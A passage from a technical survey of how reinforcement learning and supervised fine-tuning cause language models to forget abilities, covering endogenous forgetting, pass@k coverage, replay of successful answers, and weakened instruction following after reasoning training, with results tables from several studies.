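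The theorem guarantees such errors only early in training. In this example, with μ of length 1, the guarantee ends when the number of steps times the learning rate reaches about 0.004. Liang and colleagues also prove that SFT's errors on both tasks eventually vanish with a small enough learning rate, so SFT's disadvantage in this model is temporary. Ren and colleagues saw language models recover during long SFT on reasoning data, though the cause may be different.

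Under exact updates, neither method forgets if the teacher has no preferred wordings or if the new task's average prompt is zero, so the difference between the methods also disappears in these cases.

RL no longer has perfect retention when training uses a limited number of prompts. Liang and colleagues simulated eight tasks in a row with 25 prompts each. The random choice of prompts pushed the RL model's weights in irrelevant directions and caused some errors. RL still forgot less than SFT at every learning rate they tried, and SFT's irrelevant weight changes, measured as a sum of squares, were 10 to 100 times larger. In separate tests, they gave RL some incorrect rewards and replaced its exact gradients with estimates from a few sampled answers. Forgetting stayed low in both, with updates averaged over many prompts.

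The assumption that matters most for language models is that the model starts with no preferred wordings. The RL update raises the score of each correct wording in proportion to its current probability times the probability that the model is wrong. If the only two correct wordings have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, the model is wrong with probability 0.2, so their scores rise in the ratio 0.12 to 0.04. RL therefore strengthens an existing preference. If that preference is stronger in one class than in the other, RL could in principle make the same kind of error as SFT, even with a perfect reward.

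## Abilities lost during long training on a fixed problem set

In a long RL run, a model can lose the ability to solve problems of the kind it is practicing, including some it could solve before the run began. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) calls this endogenous forgetting because it comes from changes in the model while the problem set stays the same.

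### How RL changes its own training data

A developer may draw problems at random from the same set throughout a run, but GRPO learns only from those whose sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* answers does so is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

The chance that eight answers to a problem include both correct and incorrect ones is 99% if the model solves the problem half the time, 57% if its success rate is 10% or 90%, and 8% if it is 1% or 99%. As the model masters some problems, they drop out of training, and problems it used to fail take their place. The answers also change because the model settles on some ways of solving a problem and stops using others.

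Updates on the new problems can then lower the model's success rate on the mastered ones. If the rate on a mastered problem falls to 90%, the problem will probably return to training, and the model can relearn it. If the rate falls to 0.1%, recovery is unlikely, because RL can't reinforce a correct answer unless the model writes one. With eight answers per visit, that would happen about once in 125 visits, so a run that goes through the problem set 20 times has only a 15% chance of producing a correct answer.

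### Attained gain and unrecovered loss

Average accuracy can hide such losses, so Shen and colleagues follow each problem separately. Let *m_t*(*q*) be the probability that the model solves problem *q* in one attempt at checkpoint *t*, a saved copy from partway through training. Let *m\*_t*(*q*) be the highest value reached at any checkpoint so far, including the starting model. Then

$$\text{attained gain}=\mathbb{E}_q[m^*_t(q)-m_0(q)],\qquad \text{unrecovered loss}=\mathbb{E}_q[m^*_t(q)-m_t(q)]$$

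The change in average accuracy is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. Suppose a test has three problems, with these success rates in percent:

| Problem | Before training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 70 | 50 |

The attained gain is 50 points and the unrecovered loss is 20, so average accuracy rises by 30 points even though the model can no longer solve problem C. Of the 60 points lost on C, the model had 40 before training and gained the other 20 during the run. Unrecovered loss can therefore include accuracy gained during training as well as prior abilities.

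Chance can also inflate the measured forgetting, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Shen and colleagues correct for this by using half of the sampled answers to pick the best checkpoint and the other half to measure it. After this correction, they still found substantial forgetting on the mathematics problems used in training, but little on the coding problems.

Their other main measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success rate *p*, it equals

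$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem the model solves in 5% of attempts has a pass@64 of 96%, so the average pass@64 over a test is roughly the share of its problems that the model can solve at all. Researchers call this share coverage. In the three-problem example, pass@1 (ordinary accuracy) rises from 20% to 50%, while pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 67%.

### The same answers in two orders

To separate the effect of the shifting data from everything else in RL, Shen and colleagues saved every answer that had a positive advantage during a GRPO run. They then trained the original model on these answers with one pass of SFT. One run kept the order in which GRPO had produced the answers, and another shuffled them.

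They did this for competition mathematics, short programming exercises, and logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. Each cell gives the result for the original order, then for the shuffled order:

| Model and domain | Unrecovered loss | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 9.5 / 7.2 | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 7.9 / 3.6 | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 |
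| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 7.3 / 4.4 | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 4.7 / 2.9 | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, coding | 12.4 / 4.3 | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 7.3 / 2.8 | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 |

The original order caused more unrecovered loss in every row. The difference was largest for Llama on coding, where the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. Both Llama runs fitted the newest answers about equally well. On answers from earlier in training, the shuffled run kept a lower SFT loss, while the ordered run's SFT loss levelled off and then rose slowly.

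The original order also produced a higher attained gain in all six settings. On the logic puzzles, the higher gain outweighed the extra forgetting, and the ordered run finished ahead on both pass@1 and pass@64. Before training, the model solved only 6.5% of these puzzles in one attempt, so it could learn to solve many more puzzles than it could forget.

However, the pass@64 result for logic means little, because random guessing would solve about 78% of this test in 64 attempts, close to what both runs achieved. A puzzle about three people has only eight possible answers, and one about seven people has 128. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment and also kept answers from groups in which every answer was correct, the shuffled run had the higher pass@64 on logic too.

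Both SFT runs used the same answers from the same source, so only their order can explain the difference. On-policy RL always receives its data in the harmful order, which qualifies the view that on-policy data protects a model. The evidence for that view comes mainly from tests unrelated to the new task, whereas Shen and colleagues tested the kind of problem the model was training on. A model could keep its ability to follow instructions while losing some of its ways of solving equations.

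### Replaying successful answers

An RL run can store the model's old answers for reuse, though it can't mix in answers the model hasn't written yet. In Shen and colleagues' replay method, each GRPO update also includes SFT on stored correct answers, with a weight of 0.1. The method favors problems that have recently been hard for the model and leaves a gap before reusing the same problem.

| Model and domain | Pass@64 before | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, with replay | Unrecovered loss, GRPO | Unrecovered loss, with replay |
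|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter arithmetic | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
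| Llama-3.2-3B, coding | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 6.6 |

In mathematics and coding, GRPO alone reduced coverage by 6 to 18 points. With replay, coverage stayed within 3 points of the original model's. Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) was higher with replay than with GRPO alone in seven of the eight settings and 0.9 points lower in the other. For Qwen3-8B, pass@1 rose from 23.7% to 34.4% with GRPO alone and to 41.3% with replay.

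On letter-arithmetic puzzles, in which each letter of an addition stands for a digit, GRPO alone made little progress after about 150 steps, because by then the model's answers to almost every training puzzle were either all right or all wrong. GRPO alone scored 31.8% on both pass@1 and pass@64, so the model solved each puzzle either practically every time or never. With replay, pass@1 reached 58.6%. Replay had the higher unrecovered loss in this setting only because GRPO alone had learned too little to lose much.

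Shen and colleagues also compared SFT and RL directly on the same problems. In the five mathematics and coding settings where they ran both, pass@64 was 5 to 9 points higher after SFT on the shuffled GRPO answers than after GRPO. Pass@1 after SFT was about 3 points higher than after GRPO in mathematics and up to 3.5 points lower in coding.

RL therefore lost more coverage than SFT for roughly the same gain, even though SFT used a learning rate ten times as high. But the answers used for SFT came from the GRPO run, so a developer would have to run RL first to get them. SFT on answers from elsewhere might do worse.

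Replay also allowed higher learning rates. On mathematics, Shen and colleagues tried rates from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶, and training with GRPO alone collapsed at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and above. A KL penalty didn't reliably prevent the collapse. With replay, training stayed stable even at the highest rate, and the model learned more and forgot less than it did with a KL penalty at half that rate.

This suggests that high learning rates can make RL destructive, as they do with SFT, although the experiment tested only mathematics. The learning rate at which this happens must depend on the setting, because GRPO caused little forgetting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

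A KL penalty holds the model near its starting point, so it can't protect a solution the model learned later. On coding, where the original model already had high coverage, a stronger penalty preserved that coverage, but the model learned much less.

### Coverage compared with the original model

Unrecovered loss combines losses of skills the model had before RL with losses of skills it gained during RL. Comparing the RL-trained model with the base model, the model before RL, on pass@*k*, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts, isolates the loss of problems the base model could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for mathematics, coding and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds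 of attempts. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
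|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain on new problems with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Coverage fell even on the training problems.

A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On the school-level test GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. Results were similar in coding, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program must pass a set of tests. RL-trained models also vary their answers less, which may explain part of the gap between them and the base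 model. Sampling from them more randomly, to match the base model's variety, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for the cause in how an update on one problem affects others. For a small learning rate η, an update on answer *y* to problem *x* changes the log-probability of answer *y′* to problem *x′* by approximately

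$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

The product of the two answers' gradients measures how much the answers depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is negative, rewarding one correct answer makes the other less likely. As training went on, updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct answers that the base model had written to other problems. Most of the updates came from problems that the model already solved often, so the probability fell mainly for correct answers to problems it rarely solved.

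Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, and GRPO gradually eliminated the code. But code had worked better on Minerva, a test of quantitative questions. The 7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on Minerva fell from 66.9% to 60.7%, while its pass@1 rose from 11.6% to 29.4%.

Across three models and four tests, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts) fell in ten cases and rose in two. Nguyen and colleagues then trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and penalized forward KL divergence from the base model. With these changes, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.7% of Minerva problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) and 30.4% in a single attempt (pass@1), so the loss of coverage was avoidable.

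The reward also encourages narrowing, because the model gets nothing extra for finding a second way to reach a correct answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded Qwen3-8B for writing several answers at once. On programming exercises, it averaged 1.35 correct programs per set of answers, compared with 0.98 under ordinary RL.

### Whether RL can widen coverage

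Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, without enabling it to solve new ones. A fall in total coverage doesn't prove this, because a model could learn to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a mathematics problem set. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number became unsolvable as training continued. Chance affects these counts, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

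The researchers attribute the losses to training that continues after it has stopped helping. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model was solving 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%. If a model solves a problem at least once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably close to 100%. Further training on the problem can do little to raise that figure, but it can still make other solutions less likely.

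When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. GRPO would get no training signal from such groups, but their algorithm gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 and lowers its probability, which leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't yet tried. For an ordinary run, stopping early is a simpler remedy. In one comparison on Minerva, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 from 77.9% to 79.4%, closer to the base model's 80.9%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

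RL could also help a model solve new problems by making individual steps more reliable. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers this kind of explanation for how practice on solvable problems can help a model solve ones it previously couldn't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for choosing the sequence of problems deliberately, because when problems are slightly too hard for the model, ordinary RL has no correct answers to reinforce.

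Coverage seems to widen most readily in unfamiliar domains. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that ProRL, a study of prolonged RL, found lasting increases in coverage on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, but plateaus on others. Shen and colleagues similarly found wider coverage on both kinds of logic puzzle and narrower coverage in mathematics and coding.

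Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute the pattern to how many established solutions a model could forget. They pretrained a small image classifier on data in which some classes were common and others rare, then trained it further with GRPO. Training on the rare classes raised coverage at first, but coverage later declined as the network forgot the common ones. Coverage didn't shrink when they started GRPO from a network with random weights. In an unfamiliar domain, a model has few established solutions to forget, so new ones raise the total, but in a familiar domain the losses can outweigh the gains.

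### SFT on a stronger model's answers

SFT on a stronger model's answers appears to increase coverage, unlike RL. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two released models trained from it, one by RL and the other by SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The SFT model's pass@*k* was well above the base model's at every *k* they tested, whereas the RL model's fell below the base model's as *k* grew.

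In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) compared how many different solutions similar released models wrote. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each competition problem and grouped those with similar text. RL reduced the numbers of distinct wrong and distinct correct solutions, whether it started from the base model or the SFT model. SFT increased the number of distinct correct solutions but left many wrong ones. Grouping by text can count two wordings of one method as different solutions, so these results may exaggerate the variety that SFT adds.

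On this measure, RL loses coverage and SFT gains it, the reverse of the usual pattern. But the released models also differ in training data and training length, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The SFT model also learned from a stronger teacher. The new solutions it gained could outnumber any it forgot, so higher coverage doesn't show that it kept its old ones.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, provide a more closely matched comparison. They trained three Qwen2.5 models by GRPO and by SFT on the same 4,000 mathematics problems, with SFT answers from a stronger model, QwQ-32B-Preview. At each of eight checkpoints, they took the model's single most likely answer to every test question. The table gives the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly at some checkpoint but got wrong at the end, which is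 unrecovered loss with each answer counted as simply right or wrong:

| Model | OlympiadBench, GRPO / SFT | MATH-500, GRPO / SFT | GPQA, GRPO / SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0 / 15.7 | 15.8 / 16.8 | 40.9 / 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.3 / 15.0 | 17.4 / 29.8 | 45.5 / 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.3 / 19.0 | 6.4 / 14.2 | 38.9 / 49.0 |

SFT lost more on average for all three models, while GRPO lost more on OlympiadBench for two of them. The GPQA figures are mostly uninformative because the test's science questions have four options each, so a model that guessed at random at every checkpoint would score about 65% on this measure. On the two mathematics tests, the two methods lost similar amounts for Qwen2.5-7B, and SFT was clearly worse on MATH-500 for the other two models.

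These results are compatible with the coverage results, since a model's most likely answer to a question can change from correct to wrong while the model still produces the correct one in some of 256 attempts. But they mean that SFT's wider coverage doesn't guarantee that a model won't forget. A matched test of coverage would train copies of one base model on the same problems, one with RL and one with SFT, and count separately the problems each copy became able to solve and those it could no longer solve.

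## Instruction following after reasoning training

Users often specify the form of an answer, such as fewer than 100 words, exactly three bullet points, a reply in French or a text without commas. RL on mathematics usually rewards only the final result, so a model that solves the problem but ignores the rest of the request still earns the full reward. Several groups have found that reasoning models follow such instructions poorly. It is less clear how much of this RL causes, because many of these models also went through SFT and they write long reasoning before they answer.

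### What the tests check

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types. The constraints cover length, format, language, and words that the answer must include or avoid.

Some tests report two scores. Hard accuracy counts an answer only if it satisfies every constraint, while soft accuracy gives credit for the share it satisfies. If *c_i* is 1 when the answer satisfies constraint *i* and 0 when it doesn't, then for *n* constraints

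$$\text{hard}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i,\qquad \text{soft}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

If a prompt asks for an answer in French, with three bullet points, and under a word limit, a response that meets only the first two requirements scores 0 on hard accuracy and 0.67 on soft accuracy.

A reward for the final result doesn't protect compliance with such constraints. Mathematics training sets rarely include them, so compliance can drift as training changes the weights it depends on, and the reward doesn't correct it. The reward can also favor breaking a constraint. Suppose a prompt asks for a solution in under 100 words, and the model writes two solutions over the limit, both right, and two within it, one right and one wrong. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The long answers average +0.58 and the short ones −0.58, so training favors exceeding the limit.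 Correctness rewards similarly fail to protect the habit of declining unanswerable questions.

### SFT and GRPO on the same mathematics problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a test that adds one to three constraints to each of 420 mathematics problems, which range from primary-school exercises to AIME questions. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems.

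A low score alone doesn't show that training caused a loss, so the researchers also compared three released reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. IFEval scores fell from 90.4% to 78.7% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by about 23 points for each of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. However, all three reasoning models were trained with SFT on written reasoning, so these losses are not evidence about RL.

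The group's controlled experiment directly compared SFT and GRPO, starting from four Qwen2.5 models without instruction training, two of them specialized in mathematics, and using about 40,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote solutions, and the researchers kept about 18,000 that were correct and not too long. They also ran GRPO from the same starting models, GRPO after SFT, and GRPO with a format reward, which added 0.1 when the model marked off its reasoning with special tokens.

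In the table, each cell gives the gain in average accuracy on five mathematics tests, then the drops in hard and soft accuracy on MathIF:

| Model (hard accuracy before) | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO | GRPO with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (10.0) | 3.0 / 2.1 / 4.6 | 11.3 / 2.1 / 6.8 | 13.4 / 0.5 / 3.3 | 10.0 / −1.0 / −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (16.0) | 9.5 / 8.1 / 12.1 | 19.2 / 8.3 / 12.1 | 14.8 / 5.5 / 5.9 | 11.2 / 1.4 / 0.6 |
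| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (9.3) | −4.5 / 1.4 / 2.3 | 5.8 / 2.1 / 2.8 | 6.0 / 1.0 / 2.0 | 5.0 / 1.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (9.8) | 8.4 / 1.7 / 1.5 | 20.0 / 1.2 / 2.5 | 11.9 / 1.9 / 0.9 | 12.0 / 1.9 / 1.7 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training improve reasoning but weaken instruction following. But RL generally weakened it less than SFT did, and improved mathematics more with every model. Without the format reward, RL reduced soft accuracy less than SFT in all four rows. It reduced hard accuracy more than SFT only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by one prompt out of 420. The two mathematics models began with hard accuracy below 10%, so neither method could lower it much.

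Qwen2.5-7B started with the highest instruction-following score, and it is the only model whose hard accuracy fell sizably after RL. Even for this model, GRPO lowered hard accuracy about two-thirds as much as SFT did, and it raised the mathematics score by five points more. The difference in hard accuracy between the two methods is 11 prompts, which could be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.8 points. The 6.2-point difference in soft accuracy is more convincing. The training settings were mostly the software's defaults, so better-tuned SFT might have lowered accuracy less.

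On Qwen2.5-7B, adding an RL stage (GRPO) after SFT raised the mathematics score by almost 10 points, but changed hard accuracy by only one prompt and soft accuracy hardly at all. This could mean that RL did no further damage, or that SFT had left little to damage.

The format reward nearly eliminated the loss of instruction following on Qwen2.5-7B, although it doesn't check any of MathIF's constraints. Separating the reasoning from the answer may make it easier for the model to control the answer's form. But the model also improved less at mathematics with this reward, so part of the benefit may come from learning less. The format reward didn't help the mathematics models.

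### Why other RL runs kept the ability

Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. both included IFEval in their tests of prior abilities and found that RL left those abilities nearly intact. But both groups report averages over several tests, which could hide a moderate loss on IFEval.

Unlike the MathIF experiment, their runs started from instruction-tuned models and made only one or two passes through the data. Chen and colleagues also trained on multiple-choice questions and number puzzles, which need less written reasoning than competition mathematics. IFEval consists mostly of ordinary writing requests, whereas MathIF adds its constraints to the kind of problem used in training.

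Starting from a base model, one without instruction training, can't by itself explain the loss. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, also trained a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. For SFT, they used correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, written either with or without its long "thinking" mode. For GRPO, they rewarded correct answers to the same problems:

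| Training | Mathematics | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 69.2 |
| SFT on solutions with thinking | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| SFT on solutions without thinking | 32.3 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 53.8 | 70.0 |

GRPO gained 26 points in mathematics with no loss on IFEval, while SFT with thinking gained 22 points in mathematics and lost 27 on IFEval. This is the clearest retention advantage for RL among the direct comparisons on instruction following. The size of SFT's loss may depend on when training stopped. In the SFT runs described earlier, which used the same base model, IFEval scores fell after one pass through long mathematical reasoning examples but ended above their starting value after eight.

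More recent measurements of RL alone also show no average loss. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL on 7,500 competition problems. They sampled 32 answers to each instruction-following prompt before and after. The table gives the change in average success and in the share of prompts with at least one successful answer, on IFEval and on IFBench, a similar test:

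| Model and test | Average success | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

The models became more consistent, either always succeeding or always failing on many prompts where they had sometimes succeeded before. Long RL runs on mathematics show the same pattern, but here the models lost coverage on a task outside the training set. An ordinary IFEval score, which uses one answer per prompt, would show only the improvement. The loss matters if the developer plans a later RL stage on instructions, because that stage would have fewer compliant answers to reinforce. Wei and colleagues trained each model only once per setting, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

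They also ran MathIF on a separately trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base. After RL on mathematics, correct answers rose from 35.9% to 47.2%, while full compliance went from 25.0% to 25.3%. So adding constraints to mathematics problems doesn't always reveal a loss either. The 5.5-point drop after RL on Qwen2.5-7B is the exception among these results. The remaining possible explanations for it are that model's habits, the training data, and how long its answers became.

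Fu and colleagues tested answer length directly. They continued training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model made by SFT, with GRPO and different limits on answer length. Answers that ran over the limit got no reward:

| Limit during RL (tokens) | Mathematics | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 36.1 | 17.1 | 36.6 |
| 1k | 28.7 | 19.1 | 39.9 |
| 2k | 36.3 | 16.4 | 36.8 |
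| 4k | 40.0 | 16.9 | 35.9 |
| 8k | 39.8 | 14.3 | 34.1 |

The shortest limit improved compliance but hurt performance in mathematics, and the longest did the opposite. The 4k limit looks like the best choice here, since it produced the full gain in mathematics and lowered hard accuracy by one prompt. The differences between neighboring rows could be due to chance, but the trend from 1k to 8k is fairly clear. This experiment has no SFT run for comparison, but it suggests that RL's effect on instruction following depends partly on whether the reward encourages long answers.

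DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a released model trained from the same distilled model with RL on long answers, fits the trend, with a hard accuracy of 14.5%.

### Long reasoning at answer time

A model can follow instructions less well after reasoning training even if the training has not damaged its ability to follow them. If it now writes 3,000 words of reasoning before each answer, the reasoning itself may interfere with following the instructions. Comparing one model's answers with and without reasoning isolates this effect, because the weights stay the same.

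Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, made this comparison in a study of 15 models, asking each to answer directly or to reason step by step first. With reasoning, IFEval scores fell for 13 of the 14 models compared. On ComplexBench, whose instructions combine several dependent constraints, scores fell for all of them. Some results, as the percentage of constraints satisfied:

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, with reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, with reasoning |
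|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.7 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 16-point fall occurred without any training, yet it is far larger than any drop that RL caused on MathIF. The two strongest models lost less than a point on IFEval. The study also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base with large-scale RL. R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, 1.9 points below V3. Their training also differed in several other ways, but the small gap suggests that extensive RL on reasoning need not ruin instruction following.

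The researchers read the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter *q* six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but broke a simple rule, such as a word limit, or when it added something helpful but forbidden, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

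They also measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it writes the next one. GPT-4o marked the words in each instruction that stated constraints, and the researchers measured how much attention the model gave those words while writing its answer. Those words received less attention when the model reasoned before answering. Part of the drop occurs because reasoning adds tokens that also receive attention. If a constraint takes up 20 of 100 earlier tokens, evenly spread attention gives it 20%, but after 900 tokens of reasoning it gets 2%. Lower attention is a plausible cause of the failures, but the measurement alone doesn't establish this.

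The most successful remedies in this study skip reasoning when it is likely to hurt performance. Using a separately trained classifier to choose when the model reasons raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's IFEval score from 59.0% to 69.7%. Asking the model to check and revise its own answer also helped on IFEval, most of all with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which rose from 57.7% to 74.3%. Both methods work without retraining the model, so it had not lost the ability to follow instructions.

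Fu and colleagues looked for the same effect in reasoning models. Compliance was lower on answers with longer reasoning, but harder problems also produce longer reasoning, so the correlation is weak evidence that length is the cause. They then lengthened a model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and soft accuracy fell steadily the more often they did so. They also tried repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. For Qwen3-32B, this raised hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

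Repeating the instruction barely helped Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a base model trained directly with RL. Its soft accuracy rose from 32.3% to 33.1%, while its share of correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. If distance from the instruction were the main problem, a reminder should have worked here too. The model may never have learned to follow such constraints, or RL may have weakened its ability to do so. Telling which would require a score from before its RL training.

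Testing the original and RL-trained models both with and without reasoning would separate the two possible causes of worse instruction following. If the RL-trained model does worse even when both models answer directly, that would suggest a change in the model. If it does worse only with reasoning, that would suggest the length of its output is the cause.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

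A user may ask a model to write its reasoning in Spanish or keep it short to save money. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such instructions, using 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, each paired with one instruction on language, word count, a closing disclaimer, JSON format, capital letters or commas. On average, six open reasoning models followed the instruction in 15.6% of their reasoning traces, compared with 57.3% of their main responses when it applied to those instead. No model wrote its reasoning in JSON or entirely in capitals.

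Compliance was also lower on harder sets of questions, even after the researchers adjusted for reasoning length. Telling a model that it had failed and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, partly because the second attempt was often shorter and so met the word limit.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that RL with verifiable rewards may cause poor scores on ReasonIF, since it rewards results and gives little weight to the reasoning. They didn't compare models before and after RL, but Wei and colleagues later ran the same test on Qwen3-8B-Base and found 23.9% compliance before RL on mathematics and 23.5% after. In that model, RL neither taught the ability nor removed it, so poor scores on ReasonIF are not necessarily a form of forgetting.

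SFT can teach some instruction following, but in one study it also reduced the model's ability to solve problems. Kwon and colleagues rewrote reasoning traces from GPT-OSS-20B to obey the instructions and trained the model on 238 of them. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With another 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

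### Rewarding compliance

If the problem is that the reward omits compliance, the obvious remedy is to add it. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 22,000 instructions averaging 6.2 constraints each. A program checks constraints on length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B judges the rest, such as style. The program and QwQ-32B each give a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is the average of the two scores. Before training, the model's chance of producing at least one compliant answer was more than 20 percentage points higher in 64 attempts than in one, so there were plenty of successes for GRPO to reinforce.

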